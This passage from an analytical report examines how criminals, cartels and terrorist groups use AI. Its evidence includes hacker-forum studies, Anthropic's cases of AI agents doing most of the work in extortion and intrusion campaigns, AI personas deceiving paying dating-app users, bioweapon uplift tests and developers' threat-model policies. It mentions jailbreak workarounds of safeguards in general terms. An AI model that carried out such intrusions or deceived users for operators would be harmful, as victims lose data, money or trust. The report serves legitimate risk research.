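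An AI model picked out most of the 3,200 threads because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding, so on their own they gave a misleading picture. In the 600 that Hughes and colleagues sampled in other ways, other uses of AI were far more common.

Beginners gained little. Many asked for free access to "dark AI", chatbots advertised as having no safeguards, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that they had learned a criminal skill from one or used it to build a working tool. People who said they had developed one such product admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar or better results from ChatGPT. *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI* (Schneier, 2026) describes another study that found offenders both misusing ordinary AI tools and trying to develop their own. The Cambridge evidence suggests that the ordinary tools have been much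 more useful.

Offenders who could already program saved time, mostly on routine code they would otherwise have looked up. One forum member explained that people without basic coding knowledge cannot tell which part has broken, and will struggle even to ask a chatbot to fix it. The novices in Active Site's laboratory had the same difficulty with biology. From January 2026, forum members adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers, as legitimate programmers did. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results, and many people announced a finished project, then found they could not make money from it.

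AI helped beginners so little partly because they could already download a tool instead of learning to write one. Most cybercrime relies on ready-made scripts that offenders sell or give away.

The clearest gains came in schemes that earn little from each victim or customer and so depend on volume. People used AI to fill ad-funded websites, write e-books and keep up conversations in romance scams. Even in these schemes, each item earned less as more people mass-produced the same material, and Google's AI summaries reduced visits to the websites. Some romance scammers complained that potential victims now preferred to talk to chatbots.

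Safeguards also limited what offenders could do. By late 2024, forum members found that workarounds often worked for only a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough cost and trouble to hinder large-scale use, though a determined person can still get past them.

The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it may miss private groups and large criminal operations. Successful offenders also have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that a breakthrough would have led to new tools and services for sale, and they found almost none. This is a good argument for methods that earn more when sold, but a weaker one for those that earn more when kept secret.

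### One operator with many victims

AI companies have another kind of evidence, because they can read what banned users asked their models to do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including hospitals and emergency services. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. The case shows how much work one person could do, but Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

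Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a lone hacker with political motives targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. In another, someone linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as giving advice, did nearly all the work. According to CyberScoop's summary of the findings, AI had removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals.

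These cases could be consistent with the forum study, despite the apparent contradiction, if a few offenders gain a great deal from AI while most gain almost nothing. Anthropic says that it chose its most notable cases and that they are not typical misuse.

The two sources partly agree about who benefits from AI. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that a "sophisticated actor" could now do alone what might once have taken a team, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Hughes and colleagues also found that AI mainly helps people who already have skills, but they saw much smaller gains.

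Some of Anthropic's evidence suggests that AI can replace skill. In its 2025 report, Anthropic says that people with few technical skills developed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It also describes North Korean workers who got and kept engineering jobs at technology companies, although they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without AI. A state organisation backed these workers, and their employers gave them well-defined tasks. Forum beginners have neither advantage, which may help explain why they did worse.

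Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that 67.3 percent of 832 accounts in Anthropic's data had used AI to write malware. This figure covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, and does not show how many criminals use AI or how well their malware worked. Mishcon de Reya adds that more capable criminals may avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using other companies' models or open-source ones. The criminals Anthropic detects may therefore be less careful than average.

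Anthropic found no attack that depended on an entirely new technique, and it attributes the change to cheaper labour. Humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned stolen data into money, and in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step.

### Testing the four reasons

A network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China best supports the idea of quick feedback. According to Anthropic, the studio's AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. These people had to pay to keep chatting and thought the service was fully human. The studio could see almost at once which conversations made money. Terrorist attacks are far rarer, so a terrorist organisation has very few results to help it judge whether AI helps.

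Quick feedback can also make people give up on AI, as forum members may do when their coding projects earn nothing. Quick feedback explains why criminals settle on the uses that work, but not why they would favour AI in the first place.

Ideology probably explains less, although Wells describes organised criminals as pragmatists with few beliefs to restrict their choice of technology. But Hughes and colleagues found that many hackers value skill for its own sake, regard AI-written code as lazy or worry that relying on it will erode their abilities. Others objected to AI-written posts because they had come to the forums for human company. In 2026 AI was still controversial on forums devoted to programming but had become routine on those less focused on code. Like jihadists' religious objections, hackers' objections are strongest when AI threatens something they value for its own sake, and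 much weaker when they only want a job done.

Hughes and colleagues found no serious criminal tools for sale that depended on AI. The most active trade was in accounts for ordinary chatbots, and by 2026 some sellers were taking money for access they did not have. Criminal markets ought to spread AI quickly, because offenders have increasingly sold cybercrime as a service since the 2000s, so buyers can rent what they need without understanding how it works. Suicide bombing, by contrast, spread mainly between groups that had some connection. The criminal markets did make chatbots easier to get, but they also supplied ready-made scripts that left beginners with less need for them.

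The best explanation is that so much criminal work is already digital. Offenders on the forums adopted AI mainly for activities that were already heavily automated, such as running fake accounts and filling websites with content. Adoption-capacity theory would predict this, since they had to change very little about how they worked. The same reason explains much of what terrorists do with AI, because propaganda also consists of text, images and video. Uptake may therefore depend more on the kind of task than on whether a group is criminal or terrorist.

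If so, terrorists should catch up with criminal groups wherever they have similar work to do. Wells notes that terrorists were slow to adopt cryptocurrencies when few other people used them, whereas generative AI already has hundreds of millions of users.

### Mexican cartels and drones

Cartels are a useful test because they want money, as cybercriminals do, but much of their power comes from physical violence. Kempkey and colleagues cite counts of cartel drone attacks in Mexico:

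| Period | Drone attacks |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 107 |
| 2022 | 233 |
| First half of 2023 | 260 |

In July 2025 *Defense News*, citing *Intelligence Online*, reported that Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. An investigation does not prove that anyone joined for that reason, let alone that anyone took useful skills home.

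Neither training in Ukraine nor chatbots can have started the growth in attacks. Attacks rose more than twentyfold between 2020 and 2021, but Ukraine created the legion only after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and ChatGPT came out that November. Attacks then roughly doubled in 2022, and the figure for early 2023 puts them on course to double again. Returning fighters or AI could have contributed to this later growth.

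Kempkey and colleagues conclude that groups like these have so far gained human skill from war zones, not knowledge of AI. If the reports from Ukraine are true, some people risked their lives to learn in a war at a time when anyone with a phone could question a chatbot. But nobody knows whether these people tried AI first, or whether they also had other reasons to go.

The counts do not show how skilled the cartels became. A cartel that buys twice as many drones can carry out twice as many attacks without any pilot improving. To measure learning, researchers would also need to know how many attempts failed and how the cartels adapted when the authorities responded.

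### Work on a screen and work in the field

The closer a model's output is to the finished act, the less an organisation has to absorb. A fraudster who asks AI for a message gets a nearly finished product, but someone who asks how to repair a motorcycle still has to do the repair. The table is an inference from the cases above and from what these groups do.

| Activity | What AI can supply | What people still have to do |
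|---|---|---|
| Fraud by message | Most of the conversation | Appear on live video, collect the money |
| Breaking into computer networks | Much of the work, if the AI can act as well as advise | Choose victims, turn data into money |
| A street gang's protection racket | Accounts and the wording of threats | Be present, and be feared |
| Drone attacks | Explanations and some software | Get equipment, practise, fly |

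Digital work also gives faster feedback at less risk. A program that doesn't run usually produces an error message within seconds, which the user can show to the model before trying again. A failed physical attempt may destroy equipment, injure someone or attract the police.

Anthropic reports that a cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing a guided rocket. Its members already had the hardware and relevant expertise. They got as far as a test firing, which appears to have failed, and within hours they were asking Claude why. AI could do much of the programming and help them interpret the failure, but they still had to build and fire the rocket to find out whether it worked. Anthropic has no evidence that they put a weapon into use.

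Online crime can also require people. The dating-app studio used about one real person for every three AI personas, mainly because users wanted live video calls and social media contact. AI let the studio run with a smaller organisation, but it still needed one to recruit these people and pay them for each message and call.

A cartel keeps accounts, schedules shipments and translates messages, and AI should help with these tasks before it makes much difference to armed attacks. A cartel can also afford specialists who can judge the AI's answers, though it may gain less from AI because it could already pay for expert advice. A street gang that collects protection money in person has less digital work and often has nobody with technical training. It may still benefit if its members move into online fraud, where the tools are cheap and gangs do not need to control a neighbourhood.

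These are predictions, because the evidence on how cartels and gangs use AI is very thin. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technologies by Terrorist Organizations* (Siboni and Tsipsis, 2025) asserts, without giving an example in its introduction, that Latin American cartels are adopting AI against local security forces and sharing digital knowledge with insurgents. Hughes and colleagues chose to study the cybercrime underground rather than serious organised crime groups. Anthropic's criminal cases involve hackers and online fraudsters, and the Mexican drone counts do not record whether anyone consulted AI. If the kind of task matters most, investigators should find cartels using AI for bookkeeping and fraud well before they can show that it has made cartel violence more effective.

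## Can better AI make up for a weak organisation?

When Cohen and Levinthal wrote about absorptive capacity in 1990, outside knowledge mostly came in forms that were the same for everyone, such as a scientific paper or a rival's product. People without the background to understand it had to study or find somebody to explain it. An AI model can translate the paper, simplify it, look at a photograph of the reader's first attempt and answer the next question. If it can do this for anyone on any subject, a group might no longer need members who already know something about the subject, and much of the theory would be out of date.

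### What a better model changes

The strength of this objection depends on which of the six steps from question to practice a better model makes easier. The table is an inference from what current models can do.

| Step | What a stronger model can do | What it leaves to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Make sense of a badly worded question and ask for missing details | Noticing a problem that AI could help with |
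| Getting an answer | Reply in more languages, by voice or from a photograph | Electricity, a device and usually a connection |
| Judging | Make fewer mistakes and explain its reasons | Deciding whether to trust it over an experienced member |
| Passing it on | Write a version for each reader | Reaching people who are in hiding or have no phone |
| Acting | Explain each stage and suggest what went wrong | Materials, practice, discipline and surviving mistakes |
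| Keeping the lesson | Answer the same question again | Keeping skilled people alive and in the group |

Better AI can explain more clearly why an engine needs a new coil, but the group still has to get the coil. Better advice can make a fatal mistake less likely, but a group with only one specialist still has no replacement if that specialist is killed. Trust also depends only partly on the quality of the advice, since a commander may reject a correct answer because it came from a recruit's phone.

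A request has to get through every step, so making some steps easier helps only to the extent that requests get through the rest. Suppose a capable group has the same invented 80 percent chance at each step as before, so that about 26 percent of its requests are put into practice. A weak group with a 50 percent chance at each step would manage only 1.6 percent. A perfect adviser that made the first three steps certain would raise the rate to about 51 percent for the capable group and 12.5 percent for the weak one.

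The weak group would then succeed eight times as often as before, and the capable group twice as often. But the capable group's success rate would have risen by 25 percentage points and the weak group's by 11. Measured by the uplift ratio, AI would therefore appear to have helped the weak group more, even though the gap between their success rates had grown. The number of successes matters more than the ratio to the people a group threatens.

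### A business adviser in Kenya

The closest evidence on organisations comes from small firms. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 640 Kenyan business owners, whose businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés. In 2023 the researchers gave 322 of them unlimited use, through WhatsApp, of an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The other 318 received business guides written for small firms in developing countries, which served as a placebo because owners rarely use such guides. Only one owner in the study mentioned the guide when describing recent changes to the business.

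The researchers then surveyed the owners four times over about two months and combined their weekly and monthly revenues and profits into one measure. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But the researchers had planned in advance to compare firms that had performed above and below the median before the trial. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the weaker half did nearly 10 percent worse because of the adviser, while the stronger half may have done over 15 percent better.

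The weaker firms' loss is better established than the stronger firms' gain. After Otis and colleagues corrected for having run several tests, the p-value was 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, so only the loss met the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Owners in the weaker and stronger halves sent similar numbers of messages, asked about similar things and received similar advice. The average owner got nearly two dozen suggestions. Weaker owners tended to choose advice that could apply to any business, especially to advertise or cut prices. About 51 percent of weaker owners with the adviser mentioned one or the other when describing their recent changes, compared with 39 percent of those without it. Stronger owners chose changes that suited their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or gaming accessories to rent out in an internet café.

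A suggestion that sounds sensible can do harm. A shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 earns 20. If the owner cuts the price by 10 percent, the shop earns only 10 and has to sell twice as many items to make the same profit. An owner who knows that customers are staying away because the road is closed would not try a discount.

The explanation is less certain than the result, because the researchers looked for it afterwards in the wording of messages and survey answers. The AI adviser's design may also have contributed to the result. The researchers had instructed it to offer three to five suggestions for each question, which left the owner to choose among them, and it had no information about a business except what the owner wrote. A model from 2026 might prompt the owner for a shop's costs before suggesting a discount. But David Holtz, one of the researchers, concludes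 more generally in an article from Columbia Business School that "you need expertise as a complement to AI access."

The Kenyan owners were better placed to use advice than most armed groups. Nine in ten had at least started college, and an owner could ask a question, choose an answer and act on it without going through anyone else. They could also see from their sales whether a change was working. Even so, the weaker half did worse than they would have without the adviser.

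### A mathematics tutor in Sierra Leone

A trial with much newer models also found that people who started ahead gained the most. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks in late 2025, half the classes used Gemini, the company's AI model, in about half of their mathematics lessons. Teachers set the goals and led the discussions, and students worked in pairs on shared tablets or computers.

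The Gemini classes improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be very small or almost twice as large. Students with higher starting scores benefited more, by 0.195 for each additional standard deviation. On that estimate, the benefit was about 0.45 for a student who began one standard deviation above the average and about 0.06 for a student who began one below.

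Google was testing its own product, but an outside company designed and ran the mathematics tests. The other classes had ordinary lessons, so the gain may come partly from the devices and the pair work. The trial is therefore evidence about AI in a well-organised classroom, but provides little evidence of how the same students would have done with Gemini alone.

The classroom seems to have mattered a great deal. About 69 percent of the students with Gemini used it for at least the 12 hours Google had requested, whereas only around 5 percent of people typically take up new educational tools voluntarily. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that students also got better at asking questions, as the share that simply sought a solution fell from 25 percent in the first week to 10 percent in the last. The schools supplied the discipline.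 An armed group with a firm chain of command might do the same for its members, but a loose network could not.

Google wants its AI tutor to help students who start behind the most, but warns that making the AI more accurate or more personal will not achieve this by itself. It expects the main obstacles to be low motivation, weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers. Armed groups that recruit people with little schooling would face the same obstacles.

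### When advice widens gaps and when it narrows them

Otis and colleagues review other experiments with the opposite result. In these trials, people used AI to write business text or answer customers, and the weakest workers consistently gained most. Those workers had one clearly defined task, and the AI's suggestions were mostly good or mostly bad for it. The Kenyan owners had to decide which of their many problems to work on and which suggestions to ignore.

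The two sets of results are compatible if the benefit of AI depends on how much skill it takes to use an answer. Pasting an AI's reply into a message takes almost none. In the earlier arithmetic, the last three steps would then be certain, like the first three, so both groups would succeed every time and the weak group would have gained much more. If this explanation is right, AI should help weak groups catch up at translating and drafting, while capable groups pull further ahead at planning and physical work.

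In 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors with chemical or biological weapons. This fits the pattern, but Anthropic was assessing whether its model was dangerous, and did not measure whether such actors would gain more than poorly resourced ones.

The best evidence against the pattern comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. AISI also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

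These results are more worrying than those of Active Site's laboratory trial, which found a small gain at most. The results differ partly because the fivefold increase was in writing plans, and the models of 2025 already gave novices large gains on written tasks. The other finding shows that some novices can do the physical work with AI, but not how many could have done it without AI. Still, it is good evidence that inexperience does not always stop people from using AI's advice.

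### Tests of practical know-how

If models had the practical knowledge that experts learn by experience, a group might have less need for its own experts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested for this knowledge in gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI was about to release. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge in biology, it scored within about a point of o3, a leading closed model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the best models came within five points of human experts on these questions. But gpt-oss fell far short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

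The multiple-choice test covers only part of tacit knowledge. Its designers wanted questions that are obscure to anyone who does not know people in the field or has not tried the work. But every question has a written answer, so the test measures rare knowledge rather than knowledge that nobody can put into words. Passing it does not show that a model could teach someone practical manual skills.

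OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four similar tests of a much stronger model. OpenAI compares the model's results on the first, second and fourth tests with a score that only about a fifth of experts beat, and its results on the third with the experts' most common answers.

| What the test asks | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a virology experiment went wrong, sometimes with an image | 56% | 63% | 31% |
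| How to correct a faulty version of a published procedure | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Multiple-choice questions on rare practical knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| How to correct errors in unpublished procedures | 48% | 63% | 36% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses may still be able to answer. Astra passes three of the tests under this scoring, but only two otherwise. The scoring makes sense for a company estimating the most its model might be able to do, but a user who gets a refusal learns nothing. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be useful. As a precaution, it treats Astra as able to give beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, and says that laboratory studies with people may change that conclusion.

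None of these scores measures whether a user succeeds. The tests give the model a clear description of what somebody did and what went wrong, and its answer only has to match the experts' answer. Beginners have to write that description and then carry out the correction. Active Site compares high test scores to memorising a driver's manual, which does not make anyone a good driver. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at laboratory troubleshooting. However, AISI also considers knowledge alone "far from sufficient" for a model to support laboratory work as well as those experts do.

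Better models help people write better plans. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, describes a trial in which people used AI to write virology plans. Those who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody in either group produced a complete plan.

Improvement of this kind can look useless for a long time and then suddenly matter. If critical errors occurred at random and independently, the chance that a plan had none would have been about 0.1 percent with the older model (e^−6.6) and 1.4 percent with the newer one (e^−4.3). Two more proportional improvements of the same size would raise it to about 16 percent. Real errors are not independent, so the exact figures mean little, but a run of failures does not show that the next model will not help.

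AISI puts the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that still holds, an open-weight model should match OpenAI's Astra, released in September 2026, between January and May 2027.

### Mistakes that a weak user cannot see

More accurate models reduce the need for judgement, because there are fewer mistakes to catch. Suppose a model gives bad advice about engines one time in five. If an experienced mechanic notices 80 percent of the mistakes and a beginner notices 10 percent, the mechanic acts on bad advice 4 percent of the time and the beginner 18 percent. If a newer model is wrong only one time in fifty, those figures fall to 0.4 and 1.8 percent. The beginner is still four and a half times as likely to be misled, but for most purposes the difference no longer matters.

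In practice the beginner may gain less than that, because the remaining mistakes are likely to be less obvious and people who have had a hundred good answers may stop checking. Greater accuracy also does not help when the user has described the wrong problem. If a shop owner tells a model only that the shop has few customers, the model's advice cannot account for the closed road unless its questions prompt the owner to mention it.

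How much harm the remaining mistakes do depends on the task. A food schedule that is wrong one time in fifty is much better than no schedule. But former Boko Haram members said that experiments with AI's instructions had killed people. If each attempt had a 2 percent chance of a fatal error, a group that made 35 attempts would have about a 50 percent chance of at least one such error (1 − 0.98³⁵).

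### Languages and connections

Language is becoming less of a barrier. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports scores of between 90 and 93 percent on three multilingual tests, and Juelich's check of how well models handle Hausa also gave fairly high scores. But an average over many languages can hide a poor result in one with little written material, such as Kanuri, which many people speak around Lake Chad. A group can get round this if one member speaks a major language, but questions and answers then have to pass through that person.

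Internet access is improving more slowly than AI models. In 2025 only 13 percent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 percent in Mozambique used the internet. Both countries face serious terrorist violence.

These national figures exaggerate the difficulty for an organisation, which may need only one good connection. Boko Haram managed with help from contacts outside Nigeria. But if only one camp is connected, questions and answers have to travel between it and the rest of the group, which adds to transmission loss. Poor coverage is therefore more likely to push a group towards a central AI team than to stop it from using AI. An open-weight model can work without a connection, but the most capable ones need far more computing power than a phone has.

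### When AI does the work itself

The obstacles so far all concern advice, but an AI agent can do some of the work itself. OpenAI says Astra can fill in online forms, update customer records, and install and test software on its own. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI uses a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

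The objection to the theory is most convincing here. A group that wants its accounts in order no longer needs a member who understands spreadsheets. Agents can also do work that used to take years of training. OpenAI reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An organisation that can direct such an agent does not have to absorb the skill, just as a firm that hires an accountant does not have to learn accounting.

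The organisation still has to choose a goal, judge whether the agent has achieved it and use the result. An agent that scores 72.6 percent still fails often, and a user who doesn't understand the work may not notice. In online crime, people still choose the victims and collect the money. Developers can also make their agents refuse harmful work, and OpenAI says Astra, when acting as an agent, responds more safely than its predecessor to requests for help with planning violence or committing fraud.

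Agents also depend on people to do physical work. An agent could draw up the storekeeper's new food schedule, send the orders and keep the accounts, but somebody has to count the sacks every week, and if the count is wrong, the agent will order the wrong amount. It could find a supplier for the motorcycle's ignition coil, but the rider has to collect the part and fit it. For an armed attack, an agent could help with maps, messages and translation, but the group would still need people who have trained together and will turn up.

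AI agents could also take over some of an organisation's coordination work, such as sending each unit its own version of an instruction and tracking the replies. This would reduce transmission loss in a group whose members all have phones. But it would create more of the messages and records that Shapiro found dangerous for clandestine groups, and an AI agent cannot punish a unit that ignores an instruction.

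## Is the competent lone user the right threat model?

Many AI developers publish a safety policy that sets out which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. To decide this, a developer has to make assumptions about who might misuse the model, since advice that is useless to one person may be valuable to a trained chemist. Zhang examined the policies that twelve developers had published by 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of someone who might use AI for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

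### Whom developers have in mind

A few of the descriptions are precise. Magic, an AI company, described an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack. Amazon referred only to "a non-subject matter expert" in discussing weapons. Others used labels such as "well-resourced" without saying what resources they meant. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe an attacker.

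OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with an individual, requiring strong safeguards once a model can give a "novice" meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and many members of armed groups would not meet even that standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the definition, although for hacking it also considers help to "small organizations".

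Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a first degree in science or engineering. Anthropic recommends that developers show that individuals and "relatively small teams" would not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The policy has a separate threshold for new kinds of weapon. Anthropic revised that threshold in May 2026 to match the threat it had in mind more closely. The version Zhang quoted mentioned "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The threshold now describes a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading universities.

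Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* distinguishes between high- and low-skill attackers and covers both states and other groups. Its "small cells" of people with low or moderate skill, which Zhang quotes, are the closest match to a terrorist organisation in any of the policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has replaced the version in Zhang's survey. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, says that the framework's two thresholds for these weapons both concern people with low to medium resources but differ in the severity of the harm.

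| Developer | Lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background | An expert, or an AI that does all the work |
| Anthropic | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | A well-resourced team |
| Meta, as quoted by Zhang | Includes small cells with low or moderate skill | Includes a well-resourced group of highly skilled people |
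| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | The same people, but more severe harm |

The competent lone user is therefore more typical of tests than of written policies. Active Site and Los Alamos both made their volunteers work alone. The policies that mention groups do so briefly, and none of the passages that Zhang quotes explains how a group divides the work, which members may use the model or how the answers reach the others. An insurgency with thousands of poorly schooled members and a few good mechanics is larger than a small team and has no recent PhDs.

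These definitions affect what developers do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* reports that OpenAI treated two models as having reached the threshold for helping novices, and applied safeguards accordingly. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* says the model probably reached Meta's "high risk" category for chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied. But Zhang found that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly not said publicly which attackers they were guarding against. These developers most need to think about attackers in advance, because they cannot recall a model or change its safeguards after people have downloaded it.

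### Why a lone user is a convenient assumption

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if somebody can measure the abilities behind it, and one person at a laboratory bench is much easier to measure than an organisation. Researchers who test 150 people separately get 150 results, but they get only 30 if they test the same people in teams of five, and a quarrel can ruin a whole team's result.

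OpenAI also tracks a risk only if it is new, meaning that the same kind of attacker could not already do the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with older tools. This standard directs attention to weak attackers. If a rich organisation could already make a weapon by hiring specialists, AI may add nothing new, but a single graduate being able to make the same weapon would be new.

It is also cautious to assume a competent user, because this leads developers to add safeguards before anyone has succeeded in causing a disaster. But it is not cautious to infer from lone users' failures that organisations would fail too. If novices working alone fail with an AI's help, that is much weaker evidence about an organisation with a workshop and a specialist than about other lone novices.

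The assumption of a competent lone user best fits rare mass-casualty attacks. A weapon that could kill thousands has to work only once, and a large country may contain a few people who would want to use it. Organisations often have more reason to hold back than a lone attacker, who has no base of supporters to lose. Kempkey and colleagues note that groups with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, which indiscriminate killing would put at risk.

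Much of what armed groups do falls below the level of harm that these policies address. OpenAI's 2025 framework concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Its later framework includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An AI model that made each of a thousand ambushes slightly deadlier could add thousands of deaths without any single ambush exceeding OpenAI's limit. OpenAI says its other safeguards also address smaller harms, but tests designed for catastrophes will not measure how much a model helps with such attacks.

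### Too much credit for one person

The person in the threat model needs much more than a basic technical background. They have to recognise bad answers, do the practical work, find materials and keep going for months without confiding in the wrong person. Suppose one person in ten has enough judgement, one in ten enough skill and one in ten enough persistence. If these traits were independent, only one person in a thousand would have all three. They are correlated, since persistent people become more skilled, but the combination is still much rarer than a science degree.

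Few of the known lone attackers who used AI resemble the competent lone user. In the cases from 2025, AI did not seem to provide anything hard to get elsewhere. Zhang also cites research by Smith and colleagues on terrorism in the United States, which had usable dates for 272 cases. About 5 percent of the attackers planned for less than a day, and a quarter for 20 days or less. Active Site's volunteers had eight weeks, and a test that long represents only some of the people who attack. Short plans do not prove that the attackers were impatient, because the records cover groups as well as individuals, and a stabbing takes less preparation than an unusual weapon.

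Money is often short too, so a competent person may know what to do next but be unable to pay for it. Zhang reports Oftedal's finding that nearly all of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in 2026 prices. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million, in the same prices, on the programme that produced its nerve agent.

### What an organisation adds

Members of an organisation can make up for each other's weaknesses. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect lone attackers to gain mainly information and troubleshooting help from AI, while organised groups can turn the same information into action by pooling skills and equipment. One member can find a part while another learns to fit it, and a third may know from experience about a mistake that the AI's advice didn't cover.

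Groups also have access to materials and specialists that individuals lack. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that Ukraine sent the Syrian rebel group HTS about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators. The aid apparently played only a modest part in the group's success, because HTS had been making its own drones since 2019. But a government is very unlikely to send such help to an unknown individual, even one who is skilled at using a chatbot.

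Safe territory gives a group time to use its resources. Kempkey and colleagues cite Global Terrorism Index figures that place about nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98 percent of terrorism deaths in countries in conflict, and evidence that terrorist groups last longer in weak states. A group that survives a failure can learn from it and try again, whereas a lone attacker often gets only one attempt, because failure ends in death or arrest.

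A lone user has some advantages over an organisation. No advice is lost in passing it to others, there is no commander to persuade, and there are no colleagues who might inform the police. Each recruit adds labour but might also betray the group, so an organisation's capability is not simply the sum of its members' abilities.

### Do experts matter more than novices?

Some critics of the novice trials think developers should worry first about experts, who can make better use of a model's answers and so will usually benefit from a new model before novices do. If developers wait for novices to succeed in a trial, they may act long after the model has become useful to people with training. Past cases support this concern. Aum recruited science graduates, and American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

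The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one adult in a million wants to kill on a large scale, whatever their education. A country with 100 million adults would have 100 such people. If 100,000 of its adults were trained biologists, the expected number of dangerous biologists would be only 0.1. To pose the same total danger as the novices, each dangerous biologist would have to be about 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a dangerous novice.

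That is a high bar only if novices have a realistic chance. If a novice's chance is 0.001 percent and a biologist's is 1 percent, the biologist is 1,000 times as likely to succeed and already meets it. As models improve and novices' chances rise, the large number of novices matters more. Measuring how much models help experts therefore gives an earlier warning, and measuring how much they help novices shows when the danger has spread to many more people.

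The reply assumes that the wish to kill and the ability to do it have to occur in the same person by chance. Organisations weaken it because a group that wants to kill can recruit someone with the ability. That person may not need to be a leading expert. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can evaluate the answers. They think experts are more likely to gain speed and breadth than new basic skills. AI advice could make the largest difference to a group with one half-trained specialist.

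Developers consider experts mostly in connection with new or exceptionally dangerous weapons. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model that only lowers barriers for experts falls in the lowest of three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Helping an expert do modestly better with known methods would not by itself move a model to a higher tier, even if the expert worked for a group with money, equipment and time.

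### The number of attempts

To compare lone users with groups, it helps to separate how often people try from how often they succeed. Kempkey and colleagues use a standard formula for catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

Severity here means the harm that a successful attack does. Kempkey and colleagues see a realistic possibility that AI help with planning will soon raise the first two terms, and they think a rise becomes likely as AI agents improve. They think severity is unlikely to increase in the near term, because attackers still have to get materials, build what they need and avoid detection. These judgements do not cover how much each term might rise.

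To see how the terms interact, suppose that lone users make 1,000 attempts over some period, groups make 50, and all of them then get the same AI adviser.

| | Lone users | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.3% | 12.3% |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.81% | 19.2% |
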